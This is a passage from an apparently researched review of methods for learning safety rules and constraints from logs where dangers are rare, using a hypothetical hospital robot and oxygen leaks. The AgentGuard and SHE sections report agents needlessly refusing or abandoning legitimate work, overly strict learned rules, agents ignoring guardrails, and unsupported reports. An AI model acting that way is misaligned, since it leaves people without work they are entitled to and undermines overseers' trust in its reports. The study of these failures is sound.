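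Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) offer a more precise fix in *Thumb on the Scale*. They keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example perfectly, so weighting the classes has an effect again. They then derive the weight for the rare class that makes the two classes' error rates equal: *r* + (*r* − 1) × δ/(2π − δ), where *r* is the ratio of common to rare examples, π is the rare share of the data, and δ is the number of dimensions the last layer uses divided by the number of examples.

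The formula works only if δ is less than 2π, which means the number of dimensions must be less than twice the number of rare examples. With two leaks, the hospital could use at most three dimensions, and the weight would be about 20,000 instead of the usual 4,999. With more than four dimensions, no weight would make the error rates equal. These figures are only illustrative because the theory assumes a very large dataset. In a test on pictures of planes and trucks, Stromberg and colleagues retrained the layer on 20 pictures, only one or two of which showed planes. Their weight gave more balanced results than the usual one, but the results varied widely between samples.

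### Copies and synthetic examples

Oversampling adds copies of the rare examples instead of weighting them. Ling and Sheng report that duplicates lead to overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of those examples. Another method discards common examples until the proportions reflect the harm of each error. If a needless stop counts as 10 units of harm and a missed leak as 1,000,000, the hospital would keep 1 harmless run in 100,000. It has only 9,998 harmless runs, too few to keep even one.

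Synthetic oversampling creates new examples that lie between existing rare ones. If the data contains only two leaks, every synthetic leak falls on the line between them. If both happened at night on the third floor, all the synthetic ones will too.

In *GAFT*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well image models trained with altered copies of hazard images recognize a type of hazard absent from training. They had 124 images of forest hazards that had trapped a wheeled rover, some showing pale fallen logs and the rest dark, stubby pieces of wood. They trained on one type and tested on both, making twenty altered copies of each hazard image used in training and choosing a training method that gives rare examples more weight. They measured performance with the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts missed hazards more heavily than false alarms. Four standard ways of adapting an image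 model scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on the type used in training, but between 0.004 and 0.03 on the other type, below the 0.042 expected from random guessing.

Training the model first to focus on nearby objects that stick up from the ground raised its score on the unfamiliar type to 0.38. The improvement came from general knowledge that the hazard images didn't contain about what can trap a rover. All the methods used the copies, so the experiment doesn't show how much the copies helped with the familiar type.

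### Training on the worst 1 percent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for harm without requiring a list of dangerous conditions. It is the average loss over the worst share α of runs, so training to reduce it makes a robot's worst runs less bad. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) aims to train imitators whose CVaR is no worse than the expert's, and tests them on simulated control tasks. It defines CVaR as the smallest value of ν + (1/α) E[max(L − ν, 0)] over all cut-offs ν, where L is the loss from a run and E is the average over runs.

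CVaR is a weighted average in which runs in the worst share, α, get a weight of 1/α and all others get zero. For the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs, 100 runs have a weight of 100 and the other 9,900 have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is 100.

Suppose a robot ignores both leaks and wet floors. In a simulation with the same conditions as the log, its worst 100 runs would be 2 leaks and 98 wet floors, giving a CVaR (the average loss over those runs) of 20,098 units. If the simulation contained no leaks, the same robot's CVaR would be 100. Training usually uses batches, and most batches of 1,000 runs would contain no leak. Each of those batches would only improve how the robot handles ten wet floors. Averaging over only the worst 0.02 percent of runs would focus training on leaks, but would leave just 2 runs in every 10,000 to learn from.

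CVaR also needs a loss for every run. The staff's runs contain no fires, so someone has to add a fire, and the loss it causes, to the simulation.

### When weighting works

Weighting works well when a danger makes up a small share of the data but still has many examples. With 200 leaks in a million runs, a weight of 10,000 on each leak gives an effective sample size of 450. If those leaks happened in different rooms, at different hours and with different staff, the program could learn that the oxygen alarm matters and the third floor doesn't. Ling and Sheng also treat having too few rare examples as a separate problem from having an unbalanced dataset.

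The costs have to be known, but often only roughly. If a fire cost 100,000 units, the robot should stop when the chance of a leak is above about 1 in 10,000. If it cost 10,000,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,000,000. If half of all oxygen alarms are false, the chance of a leak when one sounds is 50 percent, so the robot should stop in either case. The exact cost matters more when the alarm is silent. Going on would then be safe only if the alarm caught at least half of all leaks at the lower cost, or 99.5 percent at the higher one.

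The danger also has to keep the same cause, though it can become more or less common. Elkan proves a formula for updating a probability when the frequency changes, so the hospital doesn't need to retrain anything. If the robot puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 200,000, and ageing valves then raise the overall leak rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, the updated chance is about 1 in 40,000 and the robot should stop. But the formula assumes that the new leaks look like the old ones. If the old leaks came from loose fittings near a sensor and the new ones come from a cracked pipe behind a wall, giving the old examples more weight won't help the robot recognize the new leaks.

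## Experiments with simulated robots and vehicles

In a simulator, researchers know the true constraint and can run a trained robot as often as they like, so they can check what it failed to learn. Some of the earliest experiments of this kind compared a robot's average performance with its performance on its worst runs.

### Good averages and bad tails

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks against each other. One controls the robot, and the other learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's. Training continues until the second network can hardly do so.

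*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared GAIL with a variant, also called RAIL, that adds CVaR to the quantity that training reduces. The paper tested both on five simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and measured CVaR over the worst 10 percent of runs. The table gives the average score on those runs, with signs reversed so that higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
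|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | 18 | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 25 | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 25 | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker (two legs) | 25 | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst runs scored lower than the expert's on every task except Walker, and 72 percent lower on Humanoid. RAIL improved on GAIL on every task and beat the expert on three. These figures are rough because each averages only the worst five of 50 runs. A single fall that lowered one of those five scores by 2,500 points would lower the average by 500.

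RAIL also doesn't measure harm directly. It calculates the loss from the second network's output, which reflects how different the robot's behaviour looks from the expert's. A harmless detour could therefore produce as large a loss as a fire.

Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor results on the worst runs. They weren't surprised, because the physics in these tasks is deterministic and the only randomness comes from the robot's choices. They also thought one of RAIL's published training formulas was wrong, and corrected it in their tests.

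They then added randomness to four tasks and trained on 100 expert runs of each. In CartPole, where the robot balances a pole on a moving cart, a push to the left had a 20 percent chance of being scaled to between zero and eight times its normal strength. GAIL's average score was only 11 percent below the expert's (296 against 333), but on the worst 30 percent of runs it was 63 percent below (109 against 294). RAIL, which compares the robot's worst runs with the expert's average behaviour, scored 163 on those runs. A new method that compares the robot's worst runs with the expert's worst runs scored 208.

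A method can do well on average and still do badly on its worst runs, but this difference was smaller on the other tasks. On noisy Hopper, GAIL's shortfall was 12 percent on the worst runs and 11 percent on average. On noisy Walker, it was 17 percent on the worst runs and 14 percent on average. On the fourth task, no method came close to the expert.

Choosing among trained robots also helped. Training produces a slightly different robot at each step, and when Lacotte and colleagues counted only the best ten of the last hundred, GAIL's CartPole score on the worst runs rose from 109 to 258, higher than RAIL's 229. But they picked those ten using the true losses, so a hospital could do the same only if its simulator included fires.

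Lacotte and colleagues also prove that the gap can be large. Suppose the states and actions in the robot's runs differ from the expert's by a small amount δ on average. In the worst case, the robot's CVaR over the worst share α of runs exceeds the expert's by at least δ/α, because the whole difference can fall within those runs. This lower bound is 10 times δ for the worst 10 percent of runs and 5,000 times δ for the worst 0.02 percent, which is how often the hospital has an oxygen leak.

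### Fewer examples of some tasks

The robots in those experiments fell over while doing tasks they had seen many times. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested what happens when some tasks have few demonstrations. They trained a simulated robot arm on ten household tasks, using two sets of data. The balanced set had 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task. The long-tailed set had 46 of the most common task and progressively fewer of the others, down to 5 of the rarest. Both arms started from the same pre-trained model, and each attempted every task 90 times. These are the results for the seven scarce tasks:

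| Task | Demonstrations, balanced | Demonstrations, long-tailed | Success, balanced | Success, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketchup into basket | 42 | 15 | 67.8% | 56.7% |
| Soup into basket | 47 | 11 | 68.9% | 14.4% |
| Push plate to stove | 39 | 9 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Bowl onto cabinet | 47 | 8 | 52.2% | 0% |
| Cream cheese into bowl | 39 | 7 | 41.1% | 2.2% |
| Wine bottle onto cabinet | 45 | 6 | 30.0% | 4.4% |
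| Wine bottle onto rack | 38 | 5 | 11.1% | 0% |

Average success on these tasks fell from 42.9 to 14.8 percent. On the three common tasks, it fell from 73.7 to 54.1 percent.

Imbalance and having less data are both possible causes, because the long-tailed set had 154 demonstrations instead of 435. The most common task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, yet success on it dropped from 78.9 to 56.7 percent. A third training run on 154 demonstrations divided evenly among the tasks would separate the two effects.

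Zhu and colleagues also examined whether the arm failed while approaching the object or during the rest of the task. With the long-tailed data, the arm became about four times as likely to fail during the approach on the scarce tasks, and about 1.6 times as likely to fail during the rest. For the bowl and the cabinet, the share of attempts that failed during the approach rose from 10 to 93 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the arm had learned the general idea from the common tasks but not the exact positions that the scarce ones required.

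Training the arm more often on the scarce demonstrations hardly helped. In the original data, the most common task appeared about nine times as often as the rarest. Zhu and colleagues reduced that ratio to less than two, and overall success rose only from 26.5 to 27.1 percent. Two milder adjustments lowered success to 25.1 percent. This fits the earlier point that copying a rare example adds no new information.

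Borrowing from the common tasks did help. Zhu and colleagues took recordings of the arm approaching a common object, replaced that object with one from a task with few recordings, and added the results to the training data with matching instructions. Overall success rose to 36.1 percent with six such recordings per task, but only to 32.0 percent with nine, possibly because the recordings covered only the approach. On a real arm with six tasks, the method raised success from 39.1 to 54.1 percent.

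A hospital robot could similarly learn how to back out of a room safely from the 98 runs in which staff did so for reasons unrelated to oxygen. It would still have to learn that an oxygen alarm is a reason to back out. The arm didn't have to learn when to do each task, because its instructions specified the task. Even its rarest task also made up 3 percent of the long-tailed data, a larger share than wet floors have in the hospital's log.

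### Demonstrations that never touch the constraint

A large set of demonstrations can still contain little information about a constraint. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) tried to recover a U-shaped forbidden area on a flat map. As in their earlier method, they assume that any more efficient route the expert passed up must cross the forbidden area. Their program then searches for the smallest number of rectangles that block all the more efficient routes and none of the demonstrated ones.

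With six demonstrations picked to be informative, the program recovered the U exactly. Chou and colleagues repeated the test with 35 demonstrations between random points. The program identified more of the safe area but less of the forbidden area, and the shape it recovered didn't quite match the U. Many of the random routes never came near the U, so they produced few examples of more efficient routes to learn from. Chou and colleagues say that any method of recovering constraints can need many demonstrations in this situation.

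For the hospital's leak rule, collecting six informative runs would take about 30,000 runs on average.

Fewer demonstrations are needed when the form of the constraint is known in advance. In another test, the program was told that the limits on a simulated drone's rotation formed a single box, and it recovered them from two demonstrations. But the program can't always infer the right form from the data. After two demonstrations for the U-shaped constraint, two rectangles were enough to explain the routes, and the program marked some safe ground as forbidden. The third demonstration showed that it needed three rectangles.

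Chou and colleagues note that data alone can't give a guaranteed upper limit on the number of rectangles, because some part of the constraint may never have affected a demonstration. They suggest using a generous limit if one is known from elsewhere. This avoids false certainty, but the program may then be able to classify little as definitely safe or unsafe.

### What the standard benchmarks measure

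*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common set of tests for inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Five of the tests limit a simulated robot's position. For example, a four-legged robot must not go more than 3 units backward, even though going further would earn more reward. Two others put a simulated car into traffic recorded on German motorways, with either a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a minimum gap of 20 metres to other cars.

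They set these limits by experiment, so that an agent maximizing reward without knowing them would often break them, while an agent that knew them could obey them. They rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second because the car was already going faster at the start of many scenes. They also rejected gaps of 40 and 60 metres because even an agent that knew the rule kept leaving the road to maintain the gap. The usual two-second rule recommends a gap of 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings. These choices make sense for a first benchmark, since a constraint that an agent rarely encounters can't separate good methods from bad ones. But they mean that a good score is little evidence of how well a method handles rare dangers.

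Selection also makes catastrophic conditions rare in the demonstrations. These come from agents trained with the true constraint, and the standard procedure leaves out any run that broke it.

Liu and colleagues used the benchmark to compare existing methods with a new one called VICRL. VICRL learns a range of plausible constraints rather than a single one, and requires the agent to obey every constraint it samples from that range. The table shows the percentage of 100 test runs in which the trained agent broke the true constraint.

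| Test | Neural network of Anwar and colleagues | Adversarial method | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, position | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant, position | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum, position | 73 | 100 | 39 |
| Walker, position | 19 | 0 | 7 |
| Swimmer, position | 88 | 42 | 59 |
| Car, speed | 31 | 14 | 24 |
| Car, gap | 41 | 19 | 31 |

No method was best throughout. The adversarial method, which adapts GAIL to learn constraints, had the lowest violation rates for the car but earned much less reward and went off the road significantly more often than the others. VICRL broke the speed limit on about a quarter of its drives and the gap rule on nearly a third, even though both rules came up constantly.

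Liu and colleagues also report that the methods failed to prevent collisions, especially in the tests with the gap rule. These collisions matter more than the violation rate, since the main reason to keep a gap is to prevent them.

A robot that ignored every oxygen leak would almost always pass, as with the confidence check of Subramanian and colleagues. 100 test runs would have only a 2 percent chance of including a leak, and driving through it would count as one violation, the same as stopping 19 metres from another car.

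The constraint itself can also fail to reflect how severe a violation is. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey that a common type of constraint limits only the average cost of a run, so it permits very costly states if they are unlikely enough. Suppose an ordinary violation costs 1, the limit is 0.01 per run, and the robot encounters one leak per 5,000 runs. Even if each leak counted as 50 violations, the robot could drive through every leak and stay within the limit, because the average cost would be 50/5,000, or 0.01.

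### A newer comparison

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) compares a new method, SafeQIL, with VICRL and the method of Anwar and colleagues. SafeQIL penalizes unfamiliar states without trying to infer the constraint. It estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations and discourages the agent from valuing unfamiliar states above the nearest demonstrated state.

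They recorded 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks, then tested every method on 40 runs with each of three random seeds. The table shows the average safety cost per run, which rises whenever the agent breaks a safety rule. The human demonstrators' cost was zero on every task.

| Task | No constraint | Anwar and colleagues, better of two settings | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
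| Reach a goal among obstacles | 49 | 43 | 63 | 34 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 34 | 5 | 29 |
| Drive to a button | 299 | 146 | 35 | 70 |
| Push an object | 245 | 179 | 56 | 57 |

SafeQIL had lower costs than the unconstrained agent on all four tasks, but much higher costs than the humans. Its lower costs came with very poor performance on the last two tasks, where its average reward was slightly below zero, while the humans scored 14.1 and 7.5. VICRL's rewards on those two tasks were even lower. VICRL did best on the task with a fixed boundary, which closely resembles the position limits in its own benchmark. On the tasks with obstacles, it did about as badly as unconstrained agents trained with the same underlying algorithm, whose costs were 57 and 61.

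An average cost also doesn't show whether a robot makes small mistakes on every run or occasionally makes a terrible one. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the part of SafeQIL that limits the value of unfamiliar states, the average cost on the obstacle task fell from 34 to 29, but the standard deviation between seeds rose from 2.7 to 14.0. They preferred the full version partly because it was more consistent.

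Penalizing unfamiliar states could help with an oxygen leak. If no demonstration included an alarm, a ringing alarm would look unfamiliar, and SafeQIL might learn to get away from it. But this would only work if the simulator produced alarms that SafeQIL encountered during its own training. These four tasks don't test that, because their hazards are a regular part of the task. An agent with no constraint had an average cost of at least 49 per run.

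### An experiment with one planted hazard

None of these experiments introduces a single hazard and varies its frequency and severity independently. Zhu and colleagues vary how often a task appears, but failing at a rare task does no more harm than failing at a common one. The two benchmark studies use hazards that occur constantly.

A researcher could run the missing experiment in a simulated hospital. The simulator would produce an oxygen leak on 1 run in 10, then 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 100,000. At each frequency, the researcher would set the harm from a leak at 10,000 units and then at 1,000,000, and train each method on 10,000 demonstrations. For each level of harm, the researcher would record the frequency at which each method stopped learning the rule.

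The table gives the rarest leak for which each of the simpler methods should still learn a rule, according to the formulas in earlier sections. These predictions assume that the log contains the expected number of leaks, that staff always back out, and that an unconstrained agent would drive on 90 percent of the time.

| Method | Harm of 10,000 units | Harm of 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in fit above 0.1 | 1 run in 23 | 1 run in 23 |
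| Minimum support of 0.2 percent | 1 run in 500 | 1 run in 500 |
| Total gain in fit above 3 | 1 run in 5,000 | 1 run in 5,000 |
| Minimum utility of 1,000,000 units | 1 run in 100 | 1 run in 10,000 |

Only the last method considers harm. VICRL and SafeQIL also don't use it as an input, so the severity of a leak shouldn't affect when they fail to learn the rule. But no formula predicts how rare a leak can become before they fail, so the experiment would be most informative for methods like these.

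The researcher would also need to vary the number of demonstrations to distinguish a method that needs 20 leaks from one that needs leaks in 0.2 percent of runs. Imbalance and a shortage of data are similarly hard to tell apart in the robot-arm study. To compare the three kinds of rarity, other versions of the experiment could have the simulated staff avoid the storeroom where leaks occur, or could delete every run with a leak.

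The final test should trigger a leak on every run, as in the shorter safety test that Betschinske and colleagues describe.

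## Experiments with rules learned from software and AI agent logs

Even when a log from software or an AI agent includes an accident, the learning algorithm must still select which rules to keep. Some of the newest systems select them using scores that weight every failure equally.

### Choosing rules by F1 score

AutoSpec, a system built by Ma and colleagues, revises expert-written rules in rounds. It runs the current rules over labelled traces (records of single runs) and collects the unsafe traces that no rule flagged and the safe traces that at least one rule flagged. A logic solver then looks for the simplest combination of yes-or-no properties that holds in every missed unsafe trace and in none of the wrongly flagged safe ones. AutoSpec uses these properties to propose edits, such as adding a condition or an exception to a rule, removing a condition, or adding a new rule. It tests each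 edit on all the labelled traces and keeps the one with the best F1 score if it improves on the current rules.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), ranges from 0 to 1, and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

AutoSpec does not require a pattern to appear in a minimum number of traces, so a single trace can lead to a new rule. Ma and colleagues give an example that starts with a rule flagging every network call. In the first round, AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers (programs that download software components), because the rule had wrongly flagged nine of their scripts. In the second, it adds a rule against scripts that both read a credential and contact an outside server, because the existing rules had missed one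 script that stole credentials.

However, AutoSpec keeps a rule based on one trace only if it causes very few false alarms. Suppose the hospital has 40 unsafe traces, and its rules catch 39 of them without any false alarms. Precision is 1, recall is 39/40 and F1 is 0.987. An edit that catches the last trace but also flags three safe ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 40/43, so F1 falls to 0.964 and AutoSpec rejects the edit. If the missed trace was an oxygen leak that caused a fire, the hospital has given up a rule that could prevent 1,000,000 units of harm to avoid three needless stops that would cause 30 units in total.

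Under the F1 formula, catching one more unsafe trace improves the score only if it adds fewer than 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. AutoSpec will therefore accept up to two false alarms for one extra catch when F1 is 0.5, but at most one when F1 is 0.987. The search accepts fewer false alarms per catch as the rules improve, when the unusual cases may be the only ones left to catch.

The edit would pass under the F2 score, which gives more weight to missed dangers, because it raises the score from 0.980 to 0.985. But the same edit would also pass if the trace showed a robot knocking over a vase of flowers. To distinguish a broken vase from a fire, the score would have to include how much harm each miss causes.

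Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 traces, 191 from agents running code and 100 from simulated household robots. They compared it with the experts' original rules, a language model that classified traces from examples, and a version of AutoSpec that ranked properties by coverage instead of using the logic solver.

| Method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: F1 | Household: precision | Household: recall | Household: F1 |
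|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Ranking by coverage | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The version that ranked properties by coverage never raised a false alarm, but it missed about two thirds of the unsafe code traces and half of the unsafe household ones.

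AutoSpec's household score may be slightly too high. The reported error counts cover all 52 unsafe household traces in the dataset, which suggests that the test included traces AutoSpec learned from. In a separate test on the 30 percent of tasks that Ma and colleagues set aside, F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household robots. The rules missed about 1 in 12 unsafe code traces and 1 in 9 unsafe household traces in that test.

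None of these tests shows what happens to rare dangers, because the data were nearly balanced. Unsafe runs made up 91 of the 191 code traces and 52 of the 100 household ones. The unsafe code traces covered 25 categories of risk, with at most four traces in each. A set of rules that missed all four traces in one category, and made no other mistakes, would score 0.978 on the full set of code traces, above the 0.95 target at which AutoSpec stops searching for improvements.

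False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a realistic log. AutoSpec's household rules wrongly flagged 4 of 48 safe traces. At that rate, the rules would raise about 830 false alarms in a log of 10,000 runs with two oxygen leaks, and their precision would fall below 1 percent.

AutoSpec is also limited to the properties in its library, which had 16 to 24 for each kind of agent. Ma and colleagues suggest using the traces it still gets wrong at the end to decide which properties to add. A hospital could check those traces for anything disastrous, whatever the F1 score.

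### A candidate rule from every failure

AgentGuard, from Dai and Wang, derived 15 guardrails from 461 recorded failures. It turns each failure into a candidate rule and records what the agent was doing, which action went wrong, what resulted and what evidence supports this. It then merges rules that restrict the same decision in the same circumstances. A general rule can absorb a more specific one only if it covers the same cases without blocking additional legitimate work.

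AgentGuard has no support threshold, so a failure that happened once can produce a guardrail. This is good evidence that rule mining doesn't have to depend on frequency. But AgentGuard needs at least one recorded failure, so a hospital that has never had a leak would get no leak rule from it.

Dai and Wang tested the guardrails on 100 new tasks. They ran a coding agent on each task three times with the guardrails and three times without them. Each task included a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

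| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent completed all the legitimate work it could | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent needlessly refused or abandoned work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task succeeded | 21.7% | 35.0% |

An action counted as abnormal if it went beyond the task, damaged the project or its surroundings, handled an error unsafely, or led to a report that the evidence didn't support. Such actions fell sharply, but the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work on nearly a fifth of its runs. It completed less work too, though that drop could be due to chance.

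On 33 of the 100 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally both with and without the guardrails. There may have been no guardrail for the problem, or the agent may have ignored one, since the guardrails are written instructions and can't block an action. Dai and Wang don't separate these explanations, which require different remedies. A hospital needs more data or advice if its robot has no rule about leaks, but it needs a switch that cuts the motor if the robot ignores the rule.

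Every task contained a planted problem, so the experiment doesn't test rare dangers or measure how often the guardrails would interfere with ordinary work. The reviewers could also tell which runs had guardrails. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the models of December 2026, so current agents may have quite different error rates.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from failures but accepts changes based on average results. The system revises the software around an agent: general instructions, safety rules, a memory of past failures and limits on tool use. A language model studies the agent's runs, classifies each failure by the type of harm and how it arose, and proposes small edits. The system keeps an edit only if average safety across its training tasks rises and the agent remains at least as useful.

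SHE uses the type of harm to write an edit, but the harm's severity doesn't affect whether it keeps the edit. It could therefore keep an edit that prevented two minor privacy breaches but caused one ruinous bank transfer, and reject an edit that prevented the transfer but also stopped the agent from completing one harmless task.

SHE trained on 15 tasks, each under normal conditions and five kinds of attack. It ran for 20 rounds and accepted changes in five of them. Training reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent from 8.6 to 5.5 percent. On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful requests, the harm score fell from 19.8 to 9.8 percent, so what SHE had learned was useful beyond its 15 tasks. But most of the protection against attacks came from SHE's simple starting rules and instructions, which had already reduced the success rate from 34.6 percent with no defence to 8.6 percent.

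SHE stores a lesson in its memory only if the failure remains unresolved after two rounds or returns after an edit. A failure that happened once could still lead to a new safety rule, but it wouldn't enter the memory.

One of SHE's learned rules may be too strict. A user asked an agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone. The test counted installing an app for the user as unsafe, so SHE learned to let the agent recommend apps but not install them. Some users would consider this a needless refusal.

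### Trying to break each rule

Frequency thresholds guard against coincidences by discarding rare rules, but software developers can instead test a rule by running the program again, which they can do easily. Kang and Lo (2020) do this in *Adversarial Specification Mining* to check rules about the order in which a program may perform operations, such as "open a file before reading it". Their system, DICE, accepts a candidate rule if it holds in at least one recorded run and no run contradicts it, which amounts to a support of one and a confidence of 100 percent.

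DICE then generates tests meant to break each rule. It scores tests by how close they come to a counterexample, keeps the closest ones and alters them to make the next generation. For the rule about files, a test that opens a file and then reads it is closer to a counterexample than a test that does neither, because removing one step would break the rule. If DICE finds no counterexample after 100 generations, it stops searching and keeps the rule.

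Kang and Lo tested DICE on three software components for which experts had labelled every possible rule as correct or incorrect. DICE refuted 93 percent of the incorrect rules, leaving an average of 42 per component, compared with 186 for a standard test generator. But the three components had only 133 correct rules in total, and 125 incorrect ones survived, so nearly half of the surviving rules were wrong.

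In a wider test on 11 components, DICE's models of correct use had an average F1 of 87.8 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for the leading earlier method. When Kang and Lo gave the earlier method the unusual runs that DICE had generated, its score fell to 63.4 percent. They suspect this happened because the earlier method relies partly on the probability of each next step, and so handles valid but rare steps badly. If they're right, adding rare cases to a log can make some learners perform worse.

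A hospital could test its rules like this in a simulator. If a simulated robot drove past a burst balloon and nothing happened, the hospital could drop the rule "burst balloon implies backing out". But if the simulator didn't include fires, the robot would also drive safely through an oxygen leak, and the hospital would drop the rule about leaks, which it needed most. DICE has a similar weakness. It discards test runs that raise an error or leave files open and treats the rest as correct use, so it can't detect harm that produces neither sign.

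Another way to avoid thresholds is to require a rule to fit every example. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a formula satisfied by every good trace and violated by every bad one. A single bad trace that satisfies a formula rules it out, however many good traces there are. With 20 good and 20 bad traces per system and a limit of three minutes each, the program found a formula for all 60 systems in one collection and 38 of 60 in another.

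The drawback is that the formula has to fit every trace, even a mislabelled one. Many formulas may also fit the same 40 traces. The program tries simple formulas first and returns the first one that fits, so that formula could easily have the wrong scope.

Other methods still use thresholds. In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) learn rules about the timing of events from network traffic at 21 receivers. They keep a rule only if its condition comes before a large enough share of the events it is meant to explain. The hospital's leak rule would fail any such threshold above 2 percent, because staff usually backed out for other reasons.

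Even when a rare rule is included, a combined score can hide violations of it. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two rules for treating heart patients. One requires certain tests before doctors prescribe a combination of drugs, and the other requires immediate nitroglycerin for severe chest pain. Suppose the first rule applies 100 times and staff always follow it, while the second applies twice and staff follow it once. Pooling all 102 occasions gives 99 percent compliance, whereas averaging the two rules' scores gives 75 percent. Cecconi and colleagues consider the average misleading and develop pooled measures instead. For safety, the pooled score is more misleading, because it drops only about one percentage point when one of the two patients with severe chest pain doesn't get immediate nitroglycerin. Reporting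 each rule's score separately avoids this problem.

### When a policy forbids rare but legitimate actions

Missing data can also produce rules that are too strict. An access policy determines who may open which files or doors, and it usually denies any request that no rule permits. A policy learned from a log may therefore deny legitimate requests that nobody made during the logging period. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) treats a missing permission as equivalent to a less complete log.

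*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) reports experiments with logs that contained barely 7 percent of all possible requests. The learned policies correctly granted at least 40 percent of future requests in every test, and 80 percent in some, so in the worst case they could have refused more than half of the requests they should have granted. The paper recommends using policy miners to help human administrators, not to replace them.

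A rare permission can also look like a mistake. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013) describes how to find wrongly granted permissions by looking for ones that don't fit any good general rule. The user might guess that 3 percent of permissions are errors and adjust the threshold until the program reports that many. If only one porter at a hospital may shut off the oxygen supply, that permission could easily be among them. The user is supposed to check the reported permissions before removing any, so the porter's permission is safe if the user knows what it's for.

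The rare item problem can even produce a policy that denies everything. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied public policies in which permissions were much rarer than denials. They generated candidate rules of both kinds, ranked them by the two most common measures and kept only the top ones. In all 24 tests, only one kind of rule survived, because the more common kind had 3.3 to 72.7 times as much support. A policy that denies everything never grants access wrongly, so it looks perfect to anyone who measures only that error. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore recommend reporting wrongful denials as well.

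Rules written from the text of a policy can have the same fault. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also examined four lists of forbidden requests based on the policies' text, one written by an author of the paper and three by language models. They checked the lists against every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy. The lists would have blocked between 16 and 78 percent of the requests the policies allow, usually because a sentence such as "only doctors may do this" applied to one section, while a rule elsewhere gave other people permission. Removing the faulty entries solved the problem, but finding them required the complete policy, which a hospital trying to learn its policy from a log doesn't have.

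These errors matter most in an emergency. Nobody needs to open the oxygen valve cabinet on an ordinary day, so a policy learned from such days might lock out a nurse who tries to open it during a leak. Similarly, a filter that allowed a program only the operations it had used in testing could block an emergency shutdown that had never run. A hospital whose log contains no leaks can therefore end up with a robot that drives into a leak and a policy that stops staff from dealing with it.

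### Principles drawn from people's preferences

Similar filters appear in methods for finding the principles behind people's choices between AI answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. A language model generates principles that might explain the choices, such as "prefer the shorter answer". The method groups similar principles, tests one from each group and keeps those that do well, aiming for a short list that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

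A principle that applies to very few choices can't do much to raise the share of choices that are reproduced correctly. Suppose 1 pair of answers in 5,000 includes one that tells a patient it's fine to smoke near an oxygen tank. A principle against such advice could raise that share by at most 0.02 percentage points.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that the original method often produces principles that apply to almost no pairs. Their revised version, ICAI+, tests each principle on a small sample of pairs and discards it if it applies too rarely or is wrong too often. The first criterion is a minimum support threshold, which the principle about oxygen tanks would probably fail because a small sample is unlikely to contain even one relevant pair.

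There is good reason to remove narrow principles that are too specific to be useful. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a principle that favoured answers engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. But a filter based on how often a principle applies can't distinguish this one from an equally rare principle that is vital for safety, such as one about oxygen.

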